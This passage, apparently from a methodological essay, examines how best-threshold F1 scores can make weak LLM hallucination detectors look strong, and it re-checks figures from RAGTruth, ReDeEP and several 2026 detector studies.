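A detector can be more useful than this and still report a recall of 1. Suppose that 240 of the 500 hallucinations get a very high score and the other 760 answers all get the same low one. Flagging only the 240 produces no false alarms, which many users would be happy with, but gives an F1 of only 0.649. Flagging everything gives 0.667, so the paper would report a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Those results would not show that the detector can find nearly half of the hallucinations without a false alarm. The AUROC of 0.74 would show that the scores contain some information.

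If the number of clear cases is 250 instead of 240, both thresholds have an F1 of exactly 0.667, and the reported precision and recall depend on how the program breaks ties. *BioPRM* (2026), which looks for errors in biological protocols, chooses the higher of two tied thresholds, which here would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) chooses the lowest, because a screening test should miss few patients. That rule would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Papers on hallucination detection could also differ in this choice, so a reported recall is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state its tie-breaking rule.

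A detector can also reach a recall of 1 without flagging every answer. In the altered version of the ten-answer example, flagging seven answers caught all four hallucinations at a precision of 0.57, well above the prevalence of 0.40. A recall of 1 is a warning sign when the precision is also close to the prevalence.

### Scores with few distinct values

A detector that gives only a few distinct scores has few possible thresholds, and one of them always flags every answer. Suppose the first of the ten answers kept its score of 0.95 and the other nine all had 0.50. Flagging only the first answer gives an F1 of 0.40, and flagging all ten gives 0.57. The best F1 therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.57, while the reported recall rises from 0.75 to 1.

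Confidence scores that language models state in words or numbers are often this coarse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68.4 percent of cases. A detector based on those scores could flag either all of the cases or at most 31.6 percent of them. A shorter scale doesn't help. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that one model rating its confidence from 0 to 9 used seven of the ten values, mostly 8 and 9.

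Scores with few distinct levels can still rank answers well. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. A threshold on the models' stated confidence could be set at between 1 and 13 levels. GPT-4o-mini had only two levels on one dataset, although the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.963. Recalibrating the scores cannot add levels, because answers with the same score stay together. Asking the model ten narrower questions and combining the replies raised the number of levels from two to 228, but this method takes ten calls per item and sometimes makes the ranking worse. For GPT-4.1-mini on another dataset, it reduced the area under the curve from 0.976 to 0.772.

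Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show how F1 can reward a coarse score. They had a small model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about a given passage, and treated correct answers as the positive class. The model's stated confidence took only 8 distinct values, and its AUROC was close to chance. The same model, called separately as a judge, gave scores with 13 distinct values. The best method was a linear probe on the model's internal states, with an AUROC of about 0.88.

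About 80 percent of the answers were correct. At a preset threshold of 0.5, the stated confidence had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.82, while the probe had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.95. The stated confidence therefore has the higher F1, 0.90 against 0.84, even though the probe is better at filtering out errors. Accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.89. Lowering the probe's threshold would raise its F1 to at least 0.89, but it would also let through more wrong answers.

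### Small test sets

Sampling error also affects the best F1, because choosing the maximum favours thresholds whose F1 happens to be too high on the test data.

If the hallucination rates in the two-group detector's groups are exactly two thirds and one third, flagging the suspect half and flagging everything both have a true F1 of 0.667. On a test set of 100 answers, the larger of the two F1 estimates will average about 0.69. With 10,000 answers, its average will be only about 0.002 above the true F1. But the reported recall will be 1 in roughly half of the test sets and close to 0.67 in the others, no matter how large they are.

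On a small test set, the worse option often gets the higher F1. If the hallucination rate is 65 percent in the suspect half and 35 percent in the other half, flagging everything is best in the long run. But flagging only the suspect half would score higher in about 38 percent of test sets with 100 answers, and in about 16 percent of those with 1,000. Two research groups could therefore test the same detector on the same kind of data and report recalls of 1 and 0.65.

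Medical researchers have measured a similar bias. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew simulated studies from a large database, chose the best cutoff within each study and compared the results with those for the best cutoff in the full database. The simulated studies overstated sensitivity, which is another name for recall, by the following amounts:

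| Participants | Average overstatement of recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

The share of healthy people whom the test correctly cleared was off by less than 1 point at every sample size. Recall is probably less stable because fewer participants had depression. These numbers don't carry over directly to hallucination detectors, but many of those are also tested on only a few hundred answers.

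Lipton and colleagues explain F1's winner's curse by comparing F1 with accuracy. When the threshold is chosen to maximize accuracy, the chance of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially as the test set grows, and wrong choices tend to be close to the right one. But maximizing F1 can select a threshold at the opposite extreme from the right one.

Their example is again a detector with random scores. Its top-ranked answer is a hallucination with probability π, no matter how many answers there are. When it is, flagging that answer alone gives an F1 of about 2 / (2 + πn) on a test set of n answers. This beats flagging everything if n is below

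(1 − π) / π²

The limit is 90 answers at a prevalence of 10 percent, 380 at 5 percent and 9,900 at 1 percent. Lipton and colleagues slightly overcount the missed hallucinations, and an exact count gives a limit of 1/π², or 400 answers at 5 percent. Below the limit, random scores have a probability of at least π of reaching their best F1 at a strict threshold. The true probability is higher because hallucinations can also cluster near the top of the ranking by chance and produce the best F1 there. A high precision with a very low recall on a small test set can therefore be as uninformative as a recall of 1.

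### Boundary cases in RUBRIC

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC*, give a formal definition of such extreme results. Their July 2026 paper is about training classifiers when positives are rare, as in credit card fraud, where only 0.172 percent of transactions in one dataset were positive. They choose each classifier's threshold by F1 on validation data and then apply it to the test data. They call a result a boundary case if either of these holds:

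- the chosen threshold is exactly 0 or 1;
- one of precision and recall is at most 0.05 and the other is at least 0.90.

On the fraud dataset, one of their classifiers had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.004, while another had a recall of 0.15 and a precision of 1. Both had an AUROC of 0.964, so precision and recall in these cases are a poor guide to how well a classifier ranks examples.

Yu and colleagues find that the best threshold can end up at an extreme when all the positives share a single score, or when there are so few positives that removing one changes the best threshold. HalluScan's commonsense questions have only five hallucinations, so a single changed verdict moves recall by 20 percentage points.

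They exclude boundary cases when comparing one method with another but include them in averages over many classifiers. This is a reasonable compromise if the average covers enough results, although a few extreme values can still shift it.

The definition suits fraud data better than hallucination data. In the two-group example, the detector that flagged everything had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, far above the cutoff of 0.05. It would count as a boundary case only if the program recorded the threshold as 0 instead of as the lowest score in the data. The same is true of the 16 models with a precision of 0.15 in Yeh and colleagues' study. Comparing precision with the prevalence is a more reliable check for hallucination detectors.

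## Perplexity and attention scores in a 2026 mixture-of-experts study

A reader can sometimes tell that a detector flagged every answer even when a paper reports neither precision nor recall, because an F1 equal to the all-positive baseline strongly suggests it. The August 2026 study by Fonseca and colleagues gives the number of hallucinated answers in each test set and the AUROC and F1 of 14 detectors. Some of the detectors rank answers very poorly but have a high F1, while others rank them very well but have a low F1.

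Fonseca and colleagues introduced a hallucination detector called InnerExpert and tested it on two open-weight models, OLMoE (about 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (about 26 billion). For every token, InnerExpert condenses the model's routing, attention and other internal states into 1,360 numbers for OLMoE or 4,470 for Gemma. A classifier turns these into a probability that the token is hallucinated, and the answer's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The researchers tried five kinds of classifier and compared them with nine existing detectors.

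They trained on 2,318 questions about current events that the platform RealtimeQA published in 2024 and 2025. They tested on 365 RealtimeQA questions from the first half of 2026 and 200 questions from each of four other sets: SQuAD (on Wikipedia passages), TruthfulQA (on common misconceptions), NQ-Open (from Google searches) and FreshQA (on fast-changing facts). The models answered questions both with and without a passage of evidence. According to the method description, only RealtimeQA and SQuAD questions came with evidence, but the published counts include about 200 answers with evidence for each of the other sets too.

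Another language model, GLM-5.1, labelled an answer as hallucinated if any of it was false or unsupported by the reference evidence. This rule is strict. When asked who had been named Director of the Year, Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 labelled the answer hallucinated because the winner appeared in the evidence only as the director of "Barbie". A human annotator agreed with GLM-5.1's labels on 173 of 200 answers, or 86.5 percent. Of the 27 disagreements, 20 were answers that only GLM-5.1 labelled hallucinated. Half of the 200 were answers for which GLM-5.1's label differed from that of a cruder measure based on word overlap, so the agreement on ordinary answers may be different.

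Fonseca and colleagues chose each classifier's settings on a validation set, then retrained it on the training and validation data together. They picked the threshold with the highest F1 on this combined data and applied it to the test sets. The F1 scores below therefore use thresholds carried over from the combined data, not those that give the best F1 on the test sets. Fonseca and colleagues describe this procedure for InnerExpert, and a similar one for a trained neural detector called HaluNet, but do not separately explain how they set thresholds for single scores such as perplexity.

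### Perplexity on OLMoE

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The earlier three-token answer, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, had a geometric mean of 0.6, so its perplexity is 1.67. A high perplexity means that the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it generated, which should be a sign of hallucination.

OLMoE hallucinated in 77 to 95 percent of its answers, depending on the question set. The table compares perplexity with the InnerExpert version with the highest mean F1, which uses a small neural network. The baselines are calculated from the counts of hallucinated answers.

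| Question set | Hallucinated | All-positive baseline | Perplexity AUROC | Perplexity F1 | InnerExpert AUROC | InnerExpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.146 | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| NQ-Open | 95.2% | 0.976 | 0.051 | 0.972 | 0.923 | 0.981 |
| RealtimeQA | 87.0% | 0.930 | 0.182 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| SQuAD | 77.2% | 0.872 | 0.367 | 0.874 | 0.692 | 0.875 |
| TruthfulQA | 95.2% | 0.976 | 0.113 | 0.974 | 0.826 | 0.978 |
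| Mean | 90% | 0.945 | 0.172 | 0.944 | 0.874 | 0.951 |

Perplexity usually ranks hallucinated answers below correct ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.172, yet its mean F1 is only 0.007 below the highest of any method. This is probably because its threshold flagged nearly every answer. Flagging every answer would give a mean F1 of 0.945, and perplexity's F1 is within 0.004 of this baseline's score on each set.

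On NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, only 19 of OLMoE's 400 answers were correct, so flagging every answer produces 19 false alarms and an F1 only 0.024 below a perfect score. Seven of the 14 detectors have a mean F1 between 0.944 and 0.951, although their mean AUROC ranges from 0.172 to 0.874. Only four beat the baseline, and one of those, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, also tends to rank answers in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.381.

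An inverted ranking still contains information. If its direction were reversed, perplexity would have a mean AUROC of 0.828 on OLMoE, higher than all but five of the 14 detectors. But reversing it would be risky without labels from the model being tested. On Gemma, perplexity has a mean AUROC of 0.608 in the expected direction, so reversing it there because of the OLMoE results would make it worse.

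### An attention score that matches the baseline ten times

The attention score comes from *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024). For each token in a text, the model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The score averages the logarithms of each token's weight on itself. Fonseca and colleagues sum the logarithms instead, so their version also depends on the length of the text.

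In one of the original experiments, half of the passages were hallucinated, so the baseline F1 was 0.67. Sriramanan and colleagues found that, with a Llama 2 model, the attention score had an AUROC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.69, while perplexity had an AUROC of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.68. The F1 scores were nearly equal, even though the attention score ranked the passages moderately well and perplexity ranked them only slightly better than chance.

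In the 2026 study, the attention score's F1 equals the all-positive baseline to three decimals on every question set and both models.

| Question set | OLMoE baseline | OLMoE F1 | OLMoE AUROC | Gemma baseline | Gemma F1 | Gemma AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.631 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| NQ-Open | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.711 |
| RealtimeQA | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.614 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.616 |
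| SQuAD | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.805 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.887 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.385 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.724 |

This almost certainly means that the detector flagged every answer, although the paper gives no precision or recall to confirm this. A different set of flags could produce the same F1 in any one case. On SQuAD with Gemma, for example, leaving ten answers unflagged, three of them hallucinated, would also give 0.601. But such a coincidence is very unlikely to happen ten times. In eight of the ten cases, leaving just one answer unflagged would change the third decimal of F1.

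As the previous section showed, flagging every answer can give the best F1 only if the AUROC is at most (1 + π) / 2. The attention score's AUROC is under this ceiling in nine of the ten cases, so flagging everything may have given the best F1 in those cases, even if the threshold had been tuned on the test labels. The exception is SQuAD with Gemma, where 43 percent of answers are hallucinated. The ceiling there is 0.715 and the AUROC is 0.887, so some other threshold must have a higher F1. Fonseca and colleagues therefore did not tune this threshold on the SQuAD test data.

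The same reasoning can show how much F1 the threshold lost. Suppose that no threshold reaches an F1 above f. From the formula for F1 in terms of error rates, it follows that at every threshold

TPR ≤ a × (1 + FPR·(1 − π)/π), where a = f / (2 − f)

The detector's curve must stay on or below this line, and TPR cannot exceed 1. When f is at least the all-positive baseline, the area under the line, capped at 1, gives

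AUROC ≤ 1 − π(1 − a)² / (2a(1 − π))

If f is the all-positive baseline, then a equals π and the right-hand side becomes the ceiling (1 + π) / 2. For a given AUROC, solving the inequality for the smallest possible f gives a lower bound on the best F1. With an AUROC of 0.887 and a prevalence of 43 percent, this bound is 0.73. The attention score's F1 of 0.601 was therefore at least 0.13 below the best F1 achievable with its ranking.

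The threshold probably came from data on which the attention score worked less well. On the 2026 RealtimeQA questions, the score has an AUROC of 0.616 for Gemma. If its AUROC was similar on the RealtimeQA training data, where 49 percent of answers were hallucinated, flagging every answer could easily have given the best F1. A threshold low enough to do that could then flag every SQuAD answer too, even though the score ranked those answers well.

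LLM-Check's other score, based on the model's hidden states, also matches the baseline on four of the five question sets with Gemma. One of these is NQ-Open, where the score's AUROC of 0.834 is again above the ceiling, so a useful ranking went unused.

### XGBoost on Gemma

With Gemma, the version of InnerExpert that uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, ranks answers best of the 14 detectors, with a mean AUROC of 0.912. Its mean F1 is only 0.553, compared with 0.684 for flagging every answer. The table includes a lower bound on the best F1, calculated as above and rounded down.

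| Question set | All-positive baseline | AUROC | Lowest possible best F1 | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 0.722 | 0.843 | 0.76 | 0.444 |
| NQ-Open | 0.736 | 0.865 | 0.78 | 0.410 |
| RealtimeQA | 0.705 | 0.938 | 0.84 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.601 | 0.940 | 0.80 | 0.472 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.654 | 0.974 | 0.88 | 0.636 |
| Mean | 0.684 | 0.912 | 0.81 | 0.553 |

On TruthfulQA, the detector's ranking is nearly perfect, but its F1 is below the baseline. Some threshold would have given an F1 of at least 0.88.

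The threshold was too strict on at least some of the sets. On NQ-Open, Gemma gave 233 hallucinated answers and 167 correct ones. The detector's F1 of 0.410 means that it missed more than half of the hallucinations. It found 26 percent of them if it flagged no correct answers, and 44 percent if it flagged all 167.

XGBoost beats the baseline only on RealtimeQA, which also supplied the data used to choose the threshold. The difference between RealtimeQA and the other four sets is even clearer for individual tokens, where XGBoost's F1 is 0.782 on RealtimeQA and between 0.116 and 0.175 on the others. The threshold worked fairly well on newer questions of the same kind but not on different kinds of questions.

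In HalluScan, Cherif attributed a similar failure to differences in hallucination rates between subject areas. Such differences cannot be the main reason here, because Gemma hallucinated in 49 percent of the training answers and in 43 to 58 percent of the test answers, depending on the set. The scores must have changed, so that hallucinated answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions often stayed below a threshold that suited RealtimeQA.

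Choosing the threshold on the classifier's own training data may have made this worse. For Gemma, the chosen XGBoost settings were the largest tried, with 1,000 trees up to ten levels deep. A classifier of that size can nearly memorise its training examples and give them much more extreme scores than new ones. A threshold that separates the training examples well may then work poorly on other data. Choosing the threshold on answers that the classifier never saw in training would avoid this problem, but it would not remove the difference between question sets. The threshold did reasonably well on RealtimeQA's 2026 questions, which were also new to the classifier.

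Other thresholds transferred well. The neural-network version of InnerExpert used the same tuning procedure and beat the baseline on all five sets with Gemma, by between 0.04 and 0.29. Its mean AUROC of 0.896 is slightly lower than XGBoost's, but its mean F1 of 0.849 is higher. A user who chose between the two by AUROC and kept the published threshold would therefore have picked the one with the lower mean F1. A user with some labelled answers to retune the threshold might still prefer XGBoost. *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detection from October 2026, recommends that papers report how they calibrated a detector as well as its final score, and warns that more supervision often makes detectors less portable.

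### Class imbalance and threshold sensitivity

Fonseca and colleagues write that F1 is inflated on OLMoE, probably because so many answers are hallucinated, and that the F1 ranking of methods is therefore less informative than the AUROC ranking. They attribute XGBoost's low F1 on Gemma to threshold sensitivity, not to a weaker ability to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones.

The figures support the first explanation. On OLMoE, the rank correlation between the 14 detectors' mean AUROC and mean F1 is only about 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On Gemma, which has a more even mix of answers, the correlation is 0.62, or 0.87 without XGBoost. Comparing F1 with the baseline also makes the inflation easier to judge. The best mean F1 is higher on OLMoE (0.951) than on Gemma (0.849), but it exceeds the baseline by only 0.006 on OLMoE, compared with 0.165 on Gemma.

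Class imbalance also casts doubt on a smaller claim in the paper, that methods based on repeated sampling have low F1 on Gemma but recover on OLMoE. The F1 of one such method, Semantic Energy, rises from 0.625 to 0.949, just above OLMoE's baseline. Its ranking is also much better on OLMoE, with an AUROC of 0.866 instead of 0.475. But higher F1 is poor evidence of better ranking, since perplexity's F1 rises from 0.405 to 0.944 while its AUROC falls from 0.608 to 0.172. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers support the original one, hardly recovers. The version that uses a language model to check has an F1 of 0.129 on Gemma and 0.241 on OLMoE, far below the OLMoE baseline.

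The floors in the table above confirm the explanation for XGBoost, because any ranking with those AUROCs would have a higher F1 at a well-chosen threshold. A second version of SelfCheckGPT, which uses a smaller model to look for contradictions, has the same problem with another model, OLMoE. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.869, but its F1 is 0.318. Because 95 percent of the answers are hallucinated, that F1 means the detector found only 19 or 20 percent of the hallucinations.

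Threshold sensitivity is a less convincing explanation for the attention score's token-level results. F1 on RealtimeQA is zero for both models, and Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to an unstable threshold rather than a lack of signal. But the AUROC is 0.370 for Gemma and 0.267 for OLMoE, so the ranking is inverted. A different threshold could raise F1 above zero, as flagging every token would, but it could not correct the ranking.

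### Answers with and without evidence

The high AUROCs also call for some caution. In the training data, Gemma hallucinated in 85.4 percent of its answers without evidence and 13.3 percent of those with evidence. A detector that flagged every answer written without evidence, and no others, would have an AUROC and an F1 of 0.86 on these data. It would be useless to a company whose system always supplies evidence, because it would never flag anything.

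For OLMoE, the same hypothetical detector would have an AUROC of 0.80, because all but six of the 789 correct training answers came from the version with evidence. Its F1 would be 0.75, well below the baseline of 0.91.

InnerExpert's classifiers may have partly learned to recognise evidence, because a model that copies from a passage probably behaves differently from one that answers from memory. The published results do not separate the two kinds of answers, so they cannot show how much this matters. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for a similar problem by comparing detectors with a simple baseline that uses only the text of the answers. On two collections of questions, that baseline outperformed a detector with an AUROC above 0.85. We can still compare a given detector's AUROC and F1, since both measures use the same answers and labels.

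### Similar results with preset thresholds

Both failures also occur at untuned thresholds. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether a detector trained in English works in Arabic, and vice versa. They trained small neural networks on the internal states of six language models and flagged answers that scored above 0.5. A GPT-4o judge supplied the labels.

One of the study's test sets was HalluScore, a collection of difficult Arabic questions with 206 test items. For the model Phi-4-mini, the detector had an F1 of 0.9777 in all six training runs, but a mean AUROC of only 0.57. Flagging every answer would give exactly this F1 if 197 of the 206 answers were hallucinated. F1 was also constant across runs for two other models, at 0.9700 for Aya and 0.9596 for Silma, which would fit flagging every answer if 194 and 190 were hallucinated. Aya's detector ranked answers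 much better than Phi-4-mini's, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its F1 was slightly lower, apparently because Aya hallucinated slightly less. Alansari and colleagues warn that F1 can hide a detector's collapse, and they use AUROC as their main measure.

Their results for the model Qwen2.5 resemble XGBoost's on Gemma. A detector trained and tested on HalluScore had an AUROC of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.84. When they trained it on an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA instead, its AUROC on HalluScore fell only to 0.71, but its F1 fell to 0.34.

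Detectors of AI-generated images have the same difficulty. *REALIS* (2026) tested several of them at a threshold of 0.5, using the calibrated F1 of Siblini and colleagues to remove the effect of the class mix. On the hardest images, one detector had an AUROC of 0.81 but found only 12 percent of the generated images, because it gave low scores to nearly all images, real or generated. Another had the second-highest F1 but wrongly flagged 59 percent of the real images. The rank correlation between F1 and AUROC was 0.35, so adjusting for prevalence did not make up for badly placed thresholds.

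## RAGTruth, where a near-chance score reports an F1 of 0.67

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search system supplies. The model can still contradict the documents or add things they do not contain. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 retrieval-augmented answers from six models, in which paid annotators marked the hallucinated passages. In one example, the source recommends an ultrasound between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures, but the model wrote "between 20 and 32 weeks".

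Two annotators read each answer, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. The two agreed on whether there was any hallucination in 91.8 percent of answers. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage. The rule is strict, because a statement that the documents do not mention counts as a hallucination even if it may well be true.

The models had three tasks: answering everyday questions from three web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and summarising news. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers for each model and task.

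| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 26 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 86 | 46 | 62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 95 | 31 | 57 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 | 84 | 22 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 93 | 65 | 66 |
| All | 29 | 69 | 30 | 43 |

Niu and colleagues report 48 hallucinations in GPT-4's answers to questions, but their totals imply 42, the number used in the table. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar rate of 4.4 percent for a slightly smaller release of the data. A detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 0.08 on those answers and 0.98 on Llama-2-13B's business descriptions.

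### Prompted judges

Niu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations in a test set of 900 answers per task. Both models date from 2023, so their results are no guide to current models. They produced verdicts rather than scores, so there was no threshold to tune.

The paper does not report the share of hallucinated answers in each part of the test set, and the shares for the whole collection cannot be used instead. If 29 percent of the test answers to questions were hallucinated, as in the whole collection, GPT-3.5-turbo's precision of 0.188 and recall of 0.844 would mean that it flagged about 1,180 answers, but there are only 900. The published recalls fit 160 hallucinated answers for questions, 579 for business descriptions and 204 for summaries. Apart from SelfCheckGPT's recalls, these counts reproduce every published recall after rounding except GPT-4-turbo's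 on summaries, which would be 97.5 percent instead of 97.6.

| Task | Hallucinated | All-positive baseline | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-3.5 F1 | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 17.8% | 0.302 | 0.188 | 0.844 | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.906 | 0.486 |
| Business descriptions | 64.3% | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.955 | 0.774 | 0.643 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
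| News summaries | 22.7% | 0.370 | 0.234 | 0.892 | 0.371 | 0.315 | 0.976 | 0.476 |
| All | 34.9% | 0.518 | 0.371 | 0.923 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.979 | 0.634 |

(For GPT-4-turbo on questions, the paper prints an F1 of 0.456, but the precision and recall beside it give 0.486.)

On business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo's recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, so it apparently flagged all 900 answers, including the 321 correct ones. A best-F1 search produces the same pattern with an uninformative score, but here it came from the judge's own verdicts. GPT-4-turbo was more selective on the other tasks, wrongly flagging about 39 percent of the correct answers to questions and 62 percent of the correct summaries.

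GPT-3.5-turbo's precision was within about one percentage point of the prevalence on every task, so its flags carried almost no information. A method in which one model cross-examines another did no better, even with GPT-4-turbo, and its F1 was below the all-positive baseline on all three tasks. A Llama-2-13B model that Niu and colleagues trained on the rest of RAGTruth beat the baseline on each task, with an overall F1 of 0.787.

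A detector can also raise its overall scores by recognising the task. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else, without reading the answers, would have a precision of 0.643, a recall of 0.614 and an F1 of 0.628, almost the same as GPT-4-turbo's 0.634. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting RAGTruth results for each task separately, because the tasks may contain different artefacts that a detector can exploit.

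### Perplexity and ReDeEP

In *ReDeEP* (October 2024), Sun, Zang and colleagues used RAGTruth to test a detector based on a model's internal states. They propose that hallucinations occur when a model relies too much on knowledge from its training and too little on the supplied documents. ReDeEP estimates reliance on training from the model's feed-forward layers, which store much of its knowledge, and reliance on the documents from attention heads that copy information from earlier text. The suspicion score is a weighted difference between the two estimates. One version computes it token by token, and another compares larger chunks of the answer and the documents.

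For LLaMA2-7B, the chunk version has an AUROC of 0.746 and an F1 of 0.719. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.509, the lowest of the 15 that the paper gives, and a correlation of −0.003 with the labels, so it carries practically no information about which answers are hallucinated. Yet its F1 is 0.675, the fourth highest of 18 methods.

The paper prints recall and F1 but not precision. Rearranging the definition of F1 recovers it:

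precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

| Detector (LLaMA2-7B) | AUROC | Printed recall | Printed F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.675 | 0.96 |
| Energy | 0.562 | 0.506 | 0.666 | 0.97 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.509 | 0.673 | 0.99 |
| RAGAS | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| ReDeEP, token | 0.733 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.72 |
| ReDeEP, chunk | 0.746 | 0.810 | 0.719 | 0.65 |

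With a precision of 0.96, perplexity would detect half of the hallucinations with few false alarms. This is only just possible with an AUROC of 0.509, because nearly all the hallucinations it missed would have to rank below every correct answer.

The recalls suggest a simpler explanation, that 226 of this model's 450 test answers contain hallucinations. Seven of the recalls, including both of ReDeEP's, match a whole number divided by 226 to four decimals. The chunk version's 0.8097, for example, is 183/226. The hallucination rate would then be 50.2 percent, close to the 51.8 percent that Niu and colleagues report. But perplexity's printed recall of 0.5190 does not fit, because 117/226 is 0.5177 and 118/226 is 0.5221.

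The printed values are consistent if 0.5190 is the precision instead. Flagging 420 answers, 218 of them hallucinated, gives a precision of 0.5190, a recall of 0.965 and an F1 of 0.6749, the printed value. The same swap matches the printed values for Energy, SAPLMA and two other baselines to within 0.0001. The column headed "recall" therefore probably contains precision for some methods and recall for others. This can happen if a program receives the labels and the verdicts in the wrong order, which exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

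With this correction, the counts are as follows:

| Detector | Flagged | Hallucinations found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 450 | 226 | 224 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 420 | 218 | 202 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.675 |
| RAGAS | 203 | 143 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.667 |
| ReDeEP, chunk | 283 | 183 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.719 |

Perplexity flagged 93 percent of the answers, and its F1 is only 0.006 above the all-positive baseline. RAGAS, which uses a language model to check each claim in an answer against the documents, has a slightly lower F1 but raised 60 false alarms, compared with 202 for perplexity. Few users would choose perplexity over RAGAS based on these counts.

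F1 also makes ReDeEP's advantage look small. ReDeEP's AUROC is 49 percent of the way from chance to a perfect ranking, and perplexity's is 2 percent. ReDeEP's F1 is only 15 percent of the way from the all-positive baseline to a perfect score, and perplexity's is again 2 percent. The gap in F1 could have been even smaller. At this prevalence, a detector with an AUROC as high as 0.751 may get its best F1 by flagging everything, so a detector with ReDeEP's AUROC might have had a best F1 of only 0.669.

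ReDeEP's AUROC may be partly due to the mix of tasks. On Llama-2-7B's answers in the full RAGTruth dataset, a rule that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.68. Sun and colleagues report one figure for all three tasks combined, so their results do not show how well ReDeEP ranks answers within each task.

### Where the thresholds came from

Sun and colleagues write that they chose hyperparameters on RAGTruth's validation set and tuned the baselines within the ranges that the original papers used. They do not explain how they set the thresholds for perplexity and the other baselines. At least two of those thresholds do not give the best F1 on the test data. Energy has an F1 of 0.6657 and length-normalised entropy has 0.6655, but a threshold that flags everything would raise either to 0.6686.

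The table also gives SelfCheckGPT, perplexity, length-normalised entropy and Energy exactly the same results for LLaMA2-13B as for LLaMA2-7B, although the two models wrote different answers. The recalls of other methods are consistent with 207 hallucinations for the 13B model, not 226. *LUMINA* (2025) tested perplexity again and reported an AUROC of 0.510 for the 7B model, almost the same as in the earlier table, but 0.454 for the 13B model. The AUROC for Llama3-8B was 0.713, so perplexity is not equally poor on every model.

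These problems make the baselines' recalls unusable as printed, but they do not undermine ReDeEP's own F1 for LLaMA2-7B, which matches whole-number counts without any swap. Precision, recall and F1 should come from one stated threshold. Readers can check that they do if a paper prints all three with the number of hallucinated answers.

### RAGTruth papers in 2025 and 2026

Papers still report the best F1 on RAGTruth, but some now give it less prominence. *LUMINA*, from September 2025, compares detectors mainly by AUROC, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve, on the grounds that threshold-free measures are better suited to scores. It reports the best F1 over all thresholds in an appendix, with the precision and recall at the threshold that gives that F1.

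*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 for each task, and an average that weights the tasks equally. Flagging everything would give an average F1 of 0.485. Flagging only the business descriptions did well on the pooled data, but its average F1 would be 0.26.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC, accuracy and F1, but not precision or recall. Its detector checks the names, numbers and phrases in an answer against the retrieved documents. The paper defines the detector as returning 1 for a supported answer, so it is unclear whether supported or hallucinated answers are the positive class for F1.

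Accuracy helps to settle this. If a share E of the verdicts are wrong, the true positives make up a share

F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

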